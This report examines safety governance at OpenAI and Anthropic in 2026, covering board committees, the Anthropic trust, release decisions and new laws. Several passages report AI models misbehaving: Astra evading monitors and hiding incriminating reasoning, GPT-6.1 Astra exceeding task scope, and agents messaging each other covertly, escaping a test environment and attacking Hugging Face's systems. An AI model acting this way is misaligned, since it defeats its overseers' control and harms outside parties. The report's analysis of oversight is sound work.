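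But OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor. It was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A member of the group could reasonably conclude that Astra was safer than Sol, but that OpenAI would find it harder to notice if it wasn't. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

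Management had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while staff strengthened the safeguards. On 1 September the company announced that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and that, at first, only a small group of testers would have access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Under the framework, this decision is reserved for Altman or someone he designates, but OpenAI attributed it only to "we".

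It is unclear what the committee did. OpenAI mentions neither the committee nor the Safety Advisory Group in *Path to Astra* or in the safety overview it published on the day of release. The committee presumably received a briefing and didn't stop the release. It may have approved the model, asked for changes first, or raised no objection.

If OpenAI needs the committee's approval to release a model, a committee too busy to read the evidence delays the release, but if the committee can only halt a release, the model goes out unless the members act in time. Not For Private Gain reports that the agreements provided for an approval right in a contract between the Foundation and the company, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract.

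The people reviewing Astra also had little written guidance on how much protection was enough. OpenAI had planned to add safeguards for Critical models to the framework before any model reached that level, but it hadn't done so when it rated Astra Critical. Not For Private Gain accuses the company of improvising. In OpenAI's defense, it is hard to write useful safeguards for abilities that no model yet has, and the company did slow down. It paused its largest planned training run of this kind while it prepared a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). But it restarted the run on 28 August and released Astra six days later.

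Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that OpenAI will treat its newer and weaker Frontier Governance Framework, rather than its Preparedness Framework, as the real standard, because California can penalise the company for breaking the newer one. The newer framework doesn't make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. When it published that framework, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

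### The two requests for delay

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes, because its proceedings are confidential. Six months later he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also delayed releases on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back.

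This is the best evidence that the committee has real influence. Kolter's account also suggests that OpenAI waits for the committee to finish its review before releasing a model, whatever the contract's terms. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 seem to have had no such routine.

Kolter didn't name the two models or say why they were delayed or for how long. A week's delay to finish a test would matter little to the company, while a three-month delay could make it lose a lead over its competitors. He also spoke of requesting delays, although the agreements let the committee require them. If management agreed every time, it is still unknown what would happen if it refused. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for what management was willing to give.

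### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it was holding back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's researchers had raised concerns about the model, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing its tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, also reported that the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks.

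OpenAI itself shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, on the advice of its researchers. Jain explained the decision publicly, but the Associated Press doesn't name the executive who made it or mention the committee. The committee could have asked for the delay privately, but OpenAI would then have had good reason to publicise it as an example of its oversight working.

Researchers' doubts carried more weight here than testers' doubts had before the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. The circumstances also made caution easier. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. The announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Releasing the model then could have harmed the company more than delaying it, so the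 case is weak evidence of what would happen if management badly wanted to release a model and the committee objected.

### What the committee knew before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The committee's power to halt a release could not have prevented this breach, because it happened during an internal test. The committee would have had to intervene in how the company tests and monitors its models. Its authority over safety practices in development seems to allow this, but the committee would have had to know that something was wrong.

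Some employees had seen warning signs for about two months. According to Not For Private Gain's chronology, which draws largely on OpenAI's own disclosures, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began communicating through an improvised message board in May. A team noticed but didn't understand what it meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI didn't realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face until about a week after the attack, after Hugging Face had made it public.

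No public evidence shows that anyone told the committee about these earlier signs. Its first known involvement came on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the incident and announced that the committee would oversee the investigation. If the members hadn't heard about the signs, OpenAI needs better rules about what staff must report to them, but such rules wouldn't have helped if the members knew and let the tests continue.

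The warnings were harder to recognise at the time than they are in hindsight. An engineer who doesn't see why a message board matters won't report it to a board committee, and part-time directors can't read server logs. OpenAI could require staff to report certain events automatically, such as any model getting out of its test environment. It hasn't disclosed whether it has such a rule.

After the breach, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and tightened its controls. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated how the agents behaved. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The proposal could close part of the gap in oversight. If OpenAI needed the committee's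 approval for that documentation, the committee could stop a dangerous training run months before there was a model to release.

Fifteen state attorneys general had already written to Altman on 3 August, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). They told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach, including any internal complaints or recommendations about safeguards, and not to punish whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it showed that it could do so responsibly.

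The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had negotiated the restructuring, did not sign. The fifteen who did relied on consumer protection and data privacy laws and didn't mention the committee. OpenAI did not do everything they asked, and continued to test Astra's hacking abilities that month under tighter controls. It had a reason to continue, because without such tests it couldn't have established that Astra was Critical and needed stronger safeguards. The demand to preserve records may prove more useful, because a court could one day see any warning an employee sent the committee in May or June.

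### Part-time directors with little staff

When Kolter's role became part of the restructuring in 2025, Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. Ten months later Calvin co-signed Not For Private Gain's report, which found no public evidence that anyone worked full-time helping the committee supervise the company. All the committee's members were part-time directors. The Foundation had hired people to give away money, but had no chief executive. OpenAI Group must provide the Foundation with reasonable staff and resources free of charge, but the contract isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee asked for help and didn't get it or never asked.

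Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a lawyer's question about research staff, and Not For Private Gain accepts that safety research isn't the nonprofit's job. It objects that Taylor's description omitted the nonprofit's supervision of the company, which is why the attorneys general left the nonprofit in control.

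In early September 2026, all ten of the Foundation's directors except Kolter also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. Six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo, one of the committee's original members, runs Quora, whose chatbot service Poe is a major OpenAI customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run financial companies that use OpenAI's products. A customer does not benefit from unsafe models, but may lose business if a better one is delayed.

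One advantage of overlapping membership is that directors on both boards hear more about the company. Kolter, as an observer, gets much of the same information. He can attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board, and the company must send him what it regularly sends its directors, plus anything else they receive about safety. This should help with a problem the old board had in 2023. But he gets only what the company has chosen to tell directors, and in the case of the message board, the problem may have been that nobody senior had understood it.

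Changes among the safety staff may also affect that information. In July 2026 the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left, and OpenAI placed its safety teams under an executive who also runs research, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Jain replaced him on an interim basis. The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Combining safety and research may help safety staff hear about new methods earlier, but it also means that the people who produce the committee's evidence answer to someone responsible for getting models built.

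OpenAI answered part of the criticism in September, when Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee. He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would attend OpenAI Group's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. He became the second director to sit on the Foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's, and the restructuring agreements required a second such director by late October.

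Christiano is an uncomfortable choice for the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make this risk acceptable, and that his joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices. He thinks outsiders should judge AI companies by behaviour they can verify, which is hard to do with the committee because its proceedings are confidential.

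Christiano's appointment gives the committee a second member who can read the technical evidence critically and owes no duty to OpenAI Group's shareholders. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors would still also sit on OpenAI Group's board, as would three of the committee's five members if its other members are the same as before. Christiano also has a post at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so he too is presumably part-time. He can ask better questions than most directors could, but he would still need staff to check the answers.

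### Whether crisis response counts as safety

The committee's authority is limited to "safety and security", an undefined phrase that Kolter interprets broadly. He told the Associated Press that "we're not just talking about existential concerns here", and included AI models' effects on people's mental health among the issues the committee should address. On his reading, the committee could block a new model's release because the model responds badly to suicidal users.

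The agreements partly support him, because they cover safety practices in developing and releasing models. OpenAI tested Astra on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, in which a user's intentions become clear only over many messages. It also ran separate tests for users under 18. A committee that reviews a major model's safety evaluations should see these results as well as those on hacking.

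But OpenAI can change much of its crisis response without releasing a model, including when it alerts a teenager's parents and what its reviewers must find before they call the police. The agreements don't clearly give the committee authority to review such changes. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, employees disagreed about how to handle one user's messages, and the committee would have a say in that decision only under a very broad reading of "model development and deployment". It might more plausibly review the threshold for calling the police, as a safety practice that applies to every user of a released model.

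A separate clause in California's agreement requires OpenAI to continue reducing risks to teenagers and others. Not For Private Gain rates the company "partially compliant" with it, crediting the new protections for minors but noting that plaintiffs and outside experts call them inadequate. California's attorney general can enforce this clause even if the committee has no authority over crisis response. Publishing the wording of the committee's approval right would be the simplest way for OpenAI to settle whether it has that authority.

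### The dismissed employees' letter

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three employees who worked on safety. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026). The following week, the three wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council because these bodies "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI".

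In the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He says he tried to follow OpenAI's policies, some of which the company was still writing. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and says he coordinated this with board members and senior executives. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove this access but it didn't, and that she reported a sensitive message within minutes of opening it by accident. All three deny leaking a story about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.

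OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so its account is hard to compare with the employees', but the two may partly describe the same events. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and OpenAI might describe those conversations as mishandling information. A company that has just suffered a security breach has good reason to control what information leaves it. But if OpenAI was still writing the rules for the METR investigation, as Korbak says, it will have trouble showing that he broke an established procedure. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, takes the employees' side, though he has no more access to OpenAI's evidence than other outsiders do.

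The dismissals matter to the committee because it depends on people like these three for information. When OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024, it promised that committee members would have regular contact with the safety teams. The three write that their former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns. If so, the committee will hear about fewer problems and may not be able to tell that others exist.

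The committee may not be able to do much about the dismissals, because Delaware's list of its powers doesn't include any over hiring or firing. Its members could ask management for the evidence and argue that the treatment of employees who raise concerns is one of the safety practices they are supposed to review. Balesni's account implies that some directors already knew about his work, though the letter doesn't name them or identify any as committee members.

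Even less is known about the Mission Advisory Council. The letter doesn't explain what it does, Delaware's summary of the restructuring gives it no role, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published its members or powers. The employees evidently believed it had some responsibility for safety. If it can only advise, they appealed to two advisory bodies and one that could require changes.

They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside safety assessors access to the company, to stop making models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outsiders. They feared that the company would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The four organisations will examine the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards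 and its monitoring. The rules for the pilot cover conversations with employees, disputes and the publication of findings, so the public may learn more about OpenAI's safety practices from these assessors than from the committee.

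## Anthropic's trust, board and chief executive

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company, and they set up a less direct check on themselves than OpenAI now has. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, who can overrule or replace the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy in February 2026 and sold shares to the public on 19 November. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had delayed work on its next model.

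### How the trust works

The trust has five seats. Anthropic describes the trustees as an independent body with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They hold no shares in the company and serve one-year terms. They elect their own successors, so outside investors have no vote on who joins.

The founders helped choose the first trustees. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law, who calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Frazier thinks the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

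The trust had four members when Anthropic published its share-offering documents in late October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The other three are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Only Shah remains from the original five trustees, who also included Paul Christiano, now a director of the OpenAI Foundation.

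Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the trust looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body." People who have run large institutions may be well suited to choosing directors, but they are less well placed to notice a badly designed safety test, which matters because the trust also advises the company on AI's risks.

The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with the company as a trustee. But a trustee who owns no shares may still hope for a well-paid job there. A waiting period before trustees could join the company would remove the doubt about whether that hope influences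 their decisions.

The trust's power comes from Class T stock, which pays no dividends and lets the trust elect and remove directors. When Anthropic created the stock in 2023, it planned for the trust to elect more directors as time passed and the company raised money. The trust can now elect four of the seven directors.

Even so, the trust's directors were not a majority of those serving in October 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post based on the company's charter, lists three directors chosen by the trust: Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth seat had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and the investor Yasmin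 Razavi. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could usually break a tie, so Dario Amodei would have won if the board had split evenly over a release he wanted. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the vacancy.

Anthropic has to notify the trust before it takes certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else or transferring a majority of the shares. This gives the trustees time to raise objections with the directors they elected. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, goes further and describes the trust as able to block important decisions. loops found a right to notice in the charter and thought the trust would act through its directors. Both descriptions can be right if "block" means that the directors vote a proposal down, but then the trust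 can block a decision only if enough directors side with it.

A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers involved in the design and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 forum post, objected that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Fortune (2026) describes a paper that calls the shareholders' power a "kill switch" but still rates Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's.

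There is a reasonable case for some such override, because five people who choose their own successors could turn out to be incompetent, and otherwise no one could correct the mistake. The danger is that investors would be most eager to use it just after the trust had cost them money.

### What the November listing changed

Until October, outsiders had to work out much of this from company statements and the charter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Anthropic included the trust and founder agreements among the exhibits to its share-offering documents. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock:

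| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other three directors |
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | The remaining 49.9% |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |
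| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

The founders therefore control the vote on everything except the trust's seats. Their Class F stock is a single share with no financial value, so they keep its votes even as they sell or give away their other stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each co-founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together, these shares make up roughly a tenth of the company. Each founder has promised to give away 80% of their stake.

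If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so that a new owner couldn't replace the whole board at one meeting. The trust's stock doesn't expire, and the trust's influence should grow as the founders leave.

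While the founders remain, the trust's fourth director matters most, because the trust and the founders can each fill three other seats without the other's agreement. *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, explains that the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for this "designated" seat, or its decision to remove that director without cause. If the committee refuses, Anthropic's employees vote on the matter.

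Daniela Amodei, a founder of Anthropic, sits on the nominating committee, which can challenge the trust's choice of directors. Nasdaq normally expects such committees to be independent of management, but it exempts Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its board.

If the trustees wanted to stop a release that Amodei supports, they couldn't order him to stop it. They could appoint directors who share their view to three seats, but they would need a fourth vote to win. If the nominating committee rejected their candidate for the designated seat, the question would go to people who work for Amodei and may own shares. OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023 without seeing the directors' evidence. Anthropic's employees might care more about safety than about the share price, but someone would still have to tell them what the dispute was about.

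Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The listing also seems to have given the founders more control over the "kill switch". If changing the trust takes a supermajority of general votes, outside investors can't do it alone, because they have at most 49.9%. The founders would also need support from other shareholders.

Anthropic warns investors that they generally won't be able to affect any vote "regardless of how they vote." The listing did make it easier for them to sue over the directors' balancing duty, because it cut the stake they must jointly hold to $2 million. That is about 24,000 shares at the $83 offer price reported by the Associated Press, compared with about 980 million on sale. Investors who think Anthropic spends too much on safety have the same right to sue.

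### Who approves a release

Stokel-Walker found the share-offering documents unclear on who has the final say on releasing a powerful but dangerous model. Frazier had seen no explicit requirement that the board make such decisions. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is more specific on this.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied from May 2025 until the rewrite in February 2026, staff tested whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, such as being able to give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. They wrote up the results, collected comments from inside and outside the company, and sent the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of making the policy work. Those two decided whether the model needed stronger protections and whether Anthropic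 could proceed. They also received a second report on whether the protections were good enough.

| Question | Who decided | Role of the board and trust |
|---|---|---|
| May Anthropic train or release the model? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Both received the decision and the evidence before the company went ahead |
| Are the protections strong enough? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same |
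| Should Anthropic change the policy? | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer | The trust had to be consulted |

The board and trust thus heard about a decision before it took effect, unlike OpenAI's directors, who weren't told about ChatGPT before it came out. A release didn't need the board's approval and went ahead unless the directors intervened. The trust had less power over releases. It could read the evidence and object, but if the directors did nothing, it could only replace them.

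Anthropic requires two executives to agree, which looks like a safeguard against one person's bad judgment, but founders have held both roles. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, took over as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. He understands the models better than any outside director could, but he also leads research that the policy might stop. His role carried more formal power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations, but it was less independent of the people building the model.

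The policy let employees report violations anonymously and required the officer to tell the board about serious ones. It also provided for a roughly annual outside review of whether Anthropic had followed its procedures. Such a review can establish that Amodei and Kaplan received the right report, but not whether their conclusion was correct.

Anthropic's board has since set up a safety and risk committee. A Reuters report carried by KSL names two trust-elected directors, Narasimhan and Liddell, as its members. The committee could give the trustees a more practical way to follow a release than waiting for a full board meeting, but unlike OpenAI's committee, it has no publicly established power to halt a release.

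### Dropping the promise to pause

When Anthropic introduced the Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough under its own rules, regardless of what other companies did. Version 3 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, ended this unilateral commitment.

Under the rules then in force, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to propose the change, the board had to approve it, and the company had to consult the trust. The biggest change in the policy's history therefore did not require the trustees' consent. It is unclear what they advised. If they objected, they could have threatened to elect different directors, a drastic response to a disagreement over policy.

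Kaplan gave the main reason to Time magazine, saying that it would not have helped anyone for Anthropic to stop training models and that promises to stop alone made little sense while competitors raced ahead. In the policy, Anthropic argued that if a careful developer pauses and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. The careful developer would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

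Anthropic had practical reasons too. Its tests could often show only that a model might have crossed a threshold. Governments had done less than the company had hoped in 2023. Some of the strongest protections it had expected to need, such as security that would keep out a hostile state's best hackers, were probably more than any single company could achieve.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to report regularly on the risks of its models and to publish a list of safety goals. According to Time, the company also promised to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

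The argument about careless competitors is serious, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise anyway. A commitment to pause matters most when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. If a company can withdraw the commitment once it sees that disadvantage coming, competitors and governments have little reason to rely on its next one. Anthropic had also hoped that its policy would encourage other developers to make similar promises, and withdrawing its own made that harder.

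The remaining conditions are also hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic's leaders judge whether the company is ahead, and in a close race they can honestly conclude that it isn't. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical forum post, faults Anthropic for having no clear account of how it would ever decide to halt. The old policy at least tied a pause to test results. Chris Painter of the evaluation group METR, who had read a draft, told Time he worried that without such fixed triggers, danger could increase gradually, with no single moment setting off an alarm.

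However, a fixed trigger is unreliable if its tests are ambiguous, because a company that wants to proceed can always interpret the results as permitting it. Regular risk reports may give outsiders more to challenge than a threshold the company never admits to crossing. But reports don't stop a training run, so the February decision gave Anthropic's executives more discretion, although it also gave the public more information about how they use it.

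### The six-week delay

Amodei used that discretion on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue.

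Amodei also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make models more capable. He described the wait as an experiment.

It is unclear whether the board or the trust took part in the decision to delay. Amodei may not have needed permission, since a chief executive normally decides when a project starts and the rules on approving releases don't cover delays. The directors may well have discussed the delay, especially so soon after the listing. But if Amodei could impose it alone, he can presumably end it alone, and no published test has to be passed before training begins in January.

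The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. The postponement could be this short because researchers can keep testing ideas on smaller models in the meantime, and a better-prepared training run may make up some of the lost time.

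The estimate is a poor measure of what the delay might achieve for security, though. If Anthropic's engineers spend the six weeks making the next model harder to steal, they get the full six weeks of work done before that model exists, even if the delay hardly changes when anyone first builds a dangerous system. Whether the delay was worthwhile therefore depends mostly on how staff used the time, which Anthropic could report.

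A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the share-offering documents as meaning that, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. The November delay was a small exception, and it came within two weeks of the listing, when investors would have been especially sensitive to bad news. They had no votes to prevent it. The founders' voting control and the company's status as a public benefit corporation protected Amodei from shareholders who might have wanted him to go faster. They would give the same protection to a chief executive who wanted to go faster than the trustees thought safe.

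### Whom Anthropic asks for advice

Anthropic works with ThroughLine, a company that maintains a network of crisis helplines, on how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm. In December 2025 Anthropic described software that looks for signs that a user of its Claude app may be at risk. If it finds them, the app displays a banner offering a helpline, a chat with a trained person, or local services. These options come from a ThroughLine directory that covers more than 170 countries.

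ThroughLine had supplied the numbers and had also advised Anthropic on how Claude should respond. It supported an approach in which Claude neither refuses to discuss suicide nor tries to act as a therapist. Anthropic was also working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which was bringing together clinicians, researchers and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's well-being council drew criticism for lacking a suicide-prevention specialist, while Anthropic consulted specialist organisations directly.

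Anthropic published test results with this account. In long simulated conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of cases, compared with 56% for the earlier Opus 4.1. These figures have the same limits as OpenAI's own test results, and Anthropic has since replaced both models.

These organisations advise Anthropic, which makes the decisions. ThroughLine has somewhat more leverage than an individual consultant, because the banner depends on its directory and ThroughLine could withdraw. But it would then lose a way to reach people in crisis, so withdrawing would make sense only if it thought the product was doing real damage.

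Anthropic sets out the broader rules for Claude's behaviour in Claude's constitution, a long document that it published in January 2026 and uses in training. One rule is that when someone's life is at risk, Claude should always point the user to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if the business that built the product has restricted Claude to other subjects. For example, a shop's customer-service chatbot should not ignore a customer who says he is about to kill himself.

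Anthropic named the people who wrote the constitution, including its main author, the philosopher Amanda Askell. Altman had declined to identify the equivalent team at OpenAI when Tucker Carlson asked. Anthropic also sought comments on drafts from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, and said it would probably continue to consult people in law, philosophy, theology and psychology.

Anthropic's staff had already framed the text when the outside readers saw it, and no one outside the company can trace which passages changed because of the readers' advice. That advice isn't binding. Where people disagree about what safety requires of Claude, the constitution gives the final say to Anthropic's official decision-making processes. A theologian or psychologist who thinks a passage is wrong can therefore try to persuade Askell or her colleagues, or criticise the published text, but can't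 appeal to anyone independent.

The trust also advises the board and management, particularly on AI's risks and effects on society, and Anthropic expected Bernanke to help with its economic research. This advisory work can conflict with the trustees' job of holding directors accountable, because a trustee who has helped shape a decision may find it awkward to punish the directors for it later. But a trustee who never works with the staff will learn about problems only from formal notices, so some involvement is probably worth the loss of independence.

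Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which assesses the company's progress towards its mission, ends with a commentary by the trust. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she wouldn't expect anyone to take that progress "on faith." The company plans to publish the report every year, twice as often as Delaware requires. Trustees could use it to disagree with management in public, if they are willing to do so in a document the company publishes.

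### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the signers accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. By 24 November the Center had counted more than 1,000 signatures, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

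The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to speed up, so they can't all have wanted the same remedy. Some presumably think Anthropic should stop, and others may mainly object to a company marketing itself as the safe choice. The charge that Anthropic is "not safe" leaves open whether it is more dangerous than its competitors, and the number of signatures doesn't settle that question.

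Anthropic has long defended its strategy by arguing that powerful AI is coming whether or not it takes part, so it is better for some of the leading developers to care about safety. Those developers, it says, can study the most capable models, show that precautions are practical and argue for laws that bind everyone. One of the five goals in Anthropic's public benefit report is for AI safety to become a universal practice "backstopped by law." On this view, the February decision gave up a promise that would have removed Anthropic from a race that would have continued at the same speed.

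This defence answers the complaint about pausing better than the one about self-improving AI. As Mowshowitz reads the share-offering documents, "closing the loop," or using AI to build better AI, is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. His reading supports the signers' description of what Anthropic is doing. Anthropic can reply that its rivals are trying to do the same, which is true of at least OpenAI, but each of them can offer the same excuse.

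The November delay is the best recent evidence in Anthropic's favour, since the company accepted a disadvantage that its competitors did not have to share. It came twelve days after the statement, though Amodei may have decided on it earlier. The delay also doesn't restore the rule that the organisers complained of losing in February, which would require Anthropic to stop even if its chief executive wanted to continue.

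## What the law requires of companies and directors

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because no law required the company to keep it. Voluntary policies still govern most safety decisions, but California, New York and the European Union have introduced rules since 2025. Some deal with chatbots and suicide, and others with the severe risks that safety frameworks cover.

| Rule | In force | Subject | Who enforces it | Most a breach can cost |
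|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | Suicide and self-harm | State attorney general | $15,000 a day |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Suicide and self-harm | Anyone a breach injures | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Severe risks | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Severe risks | State attorney general, alongside an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
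| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Severe risks | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater |

### What a chatbot company owes a suicidal user

The California Legislature's *CA SB243* makes the operator of a companion chatbot responsible for complying. The operator may not let the chatbot talk to users without maintaining a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. At a minimum, the chatbot must refer a user who expresses suicidal thoughts to a hotline or crisis text line. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

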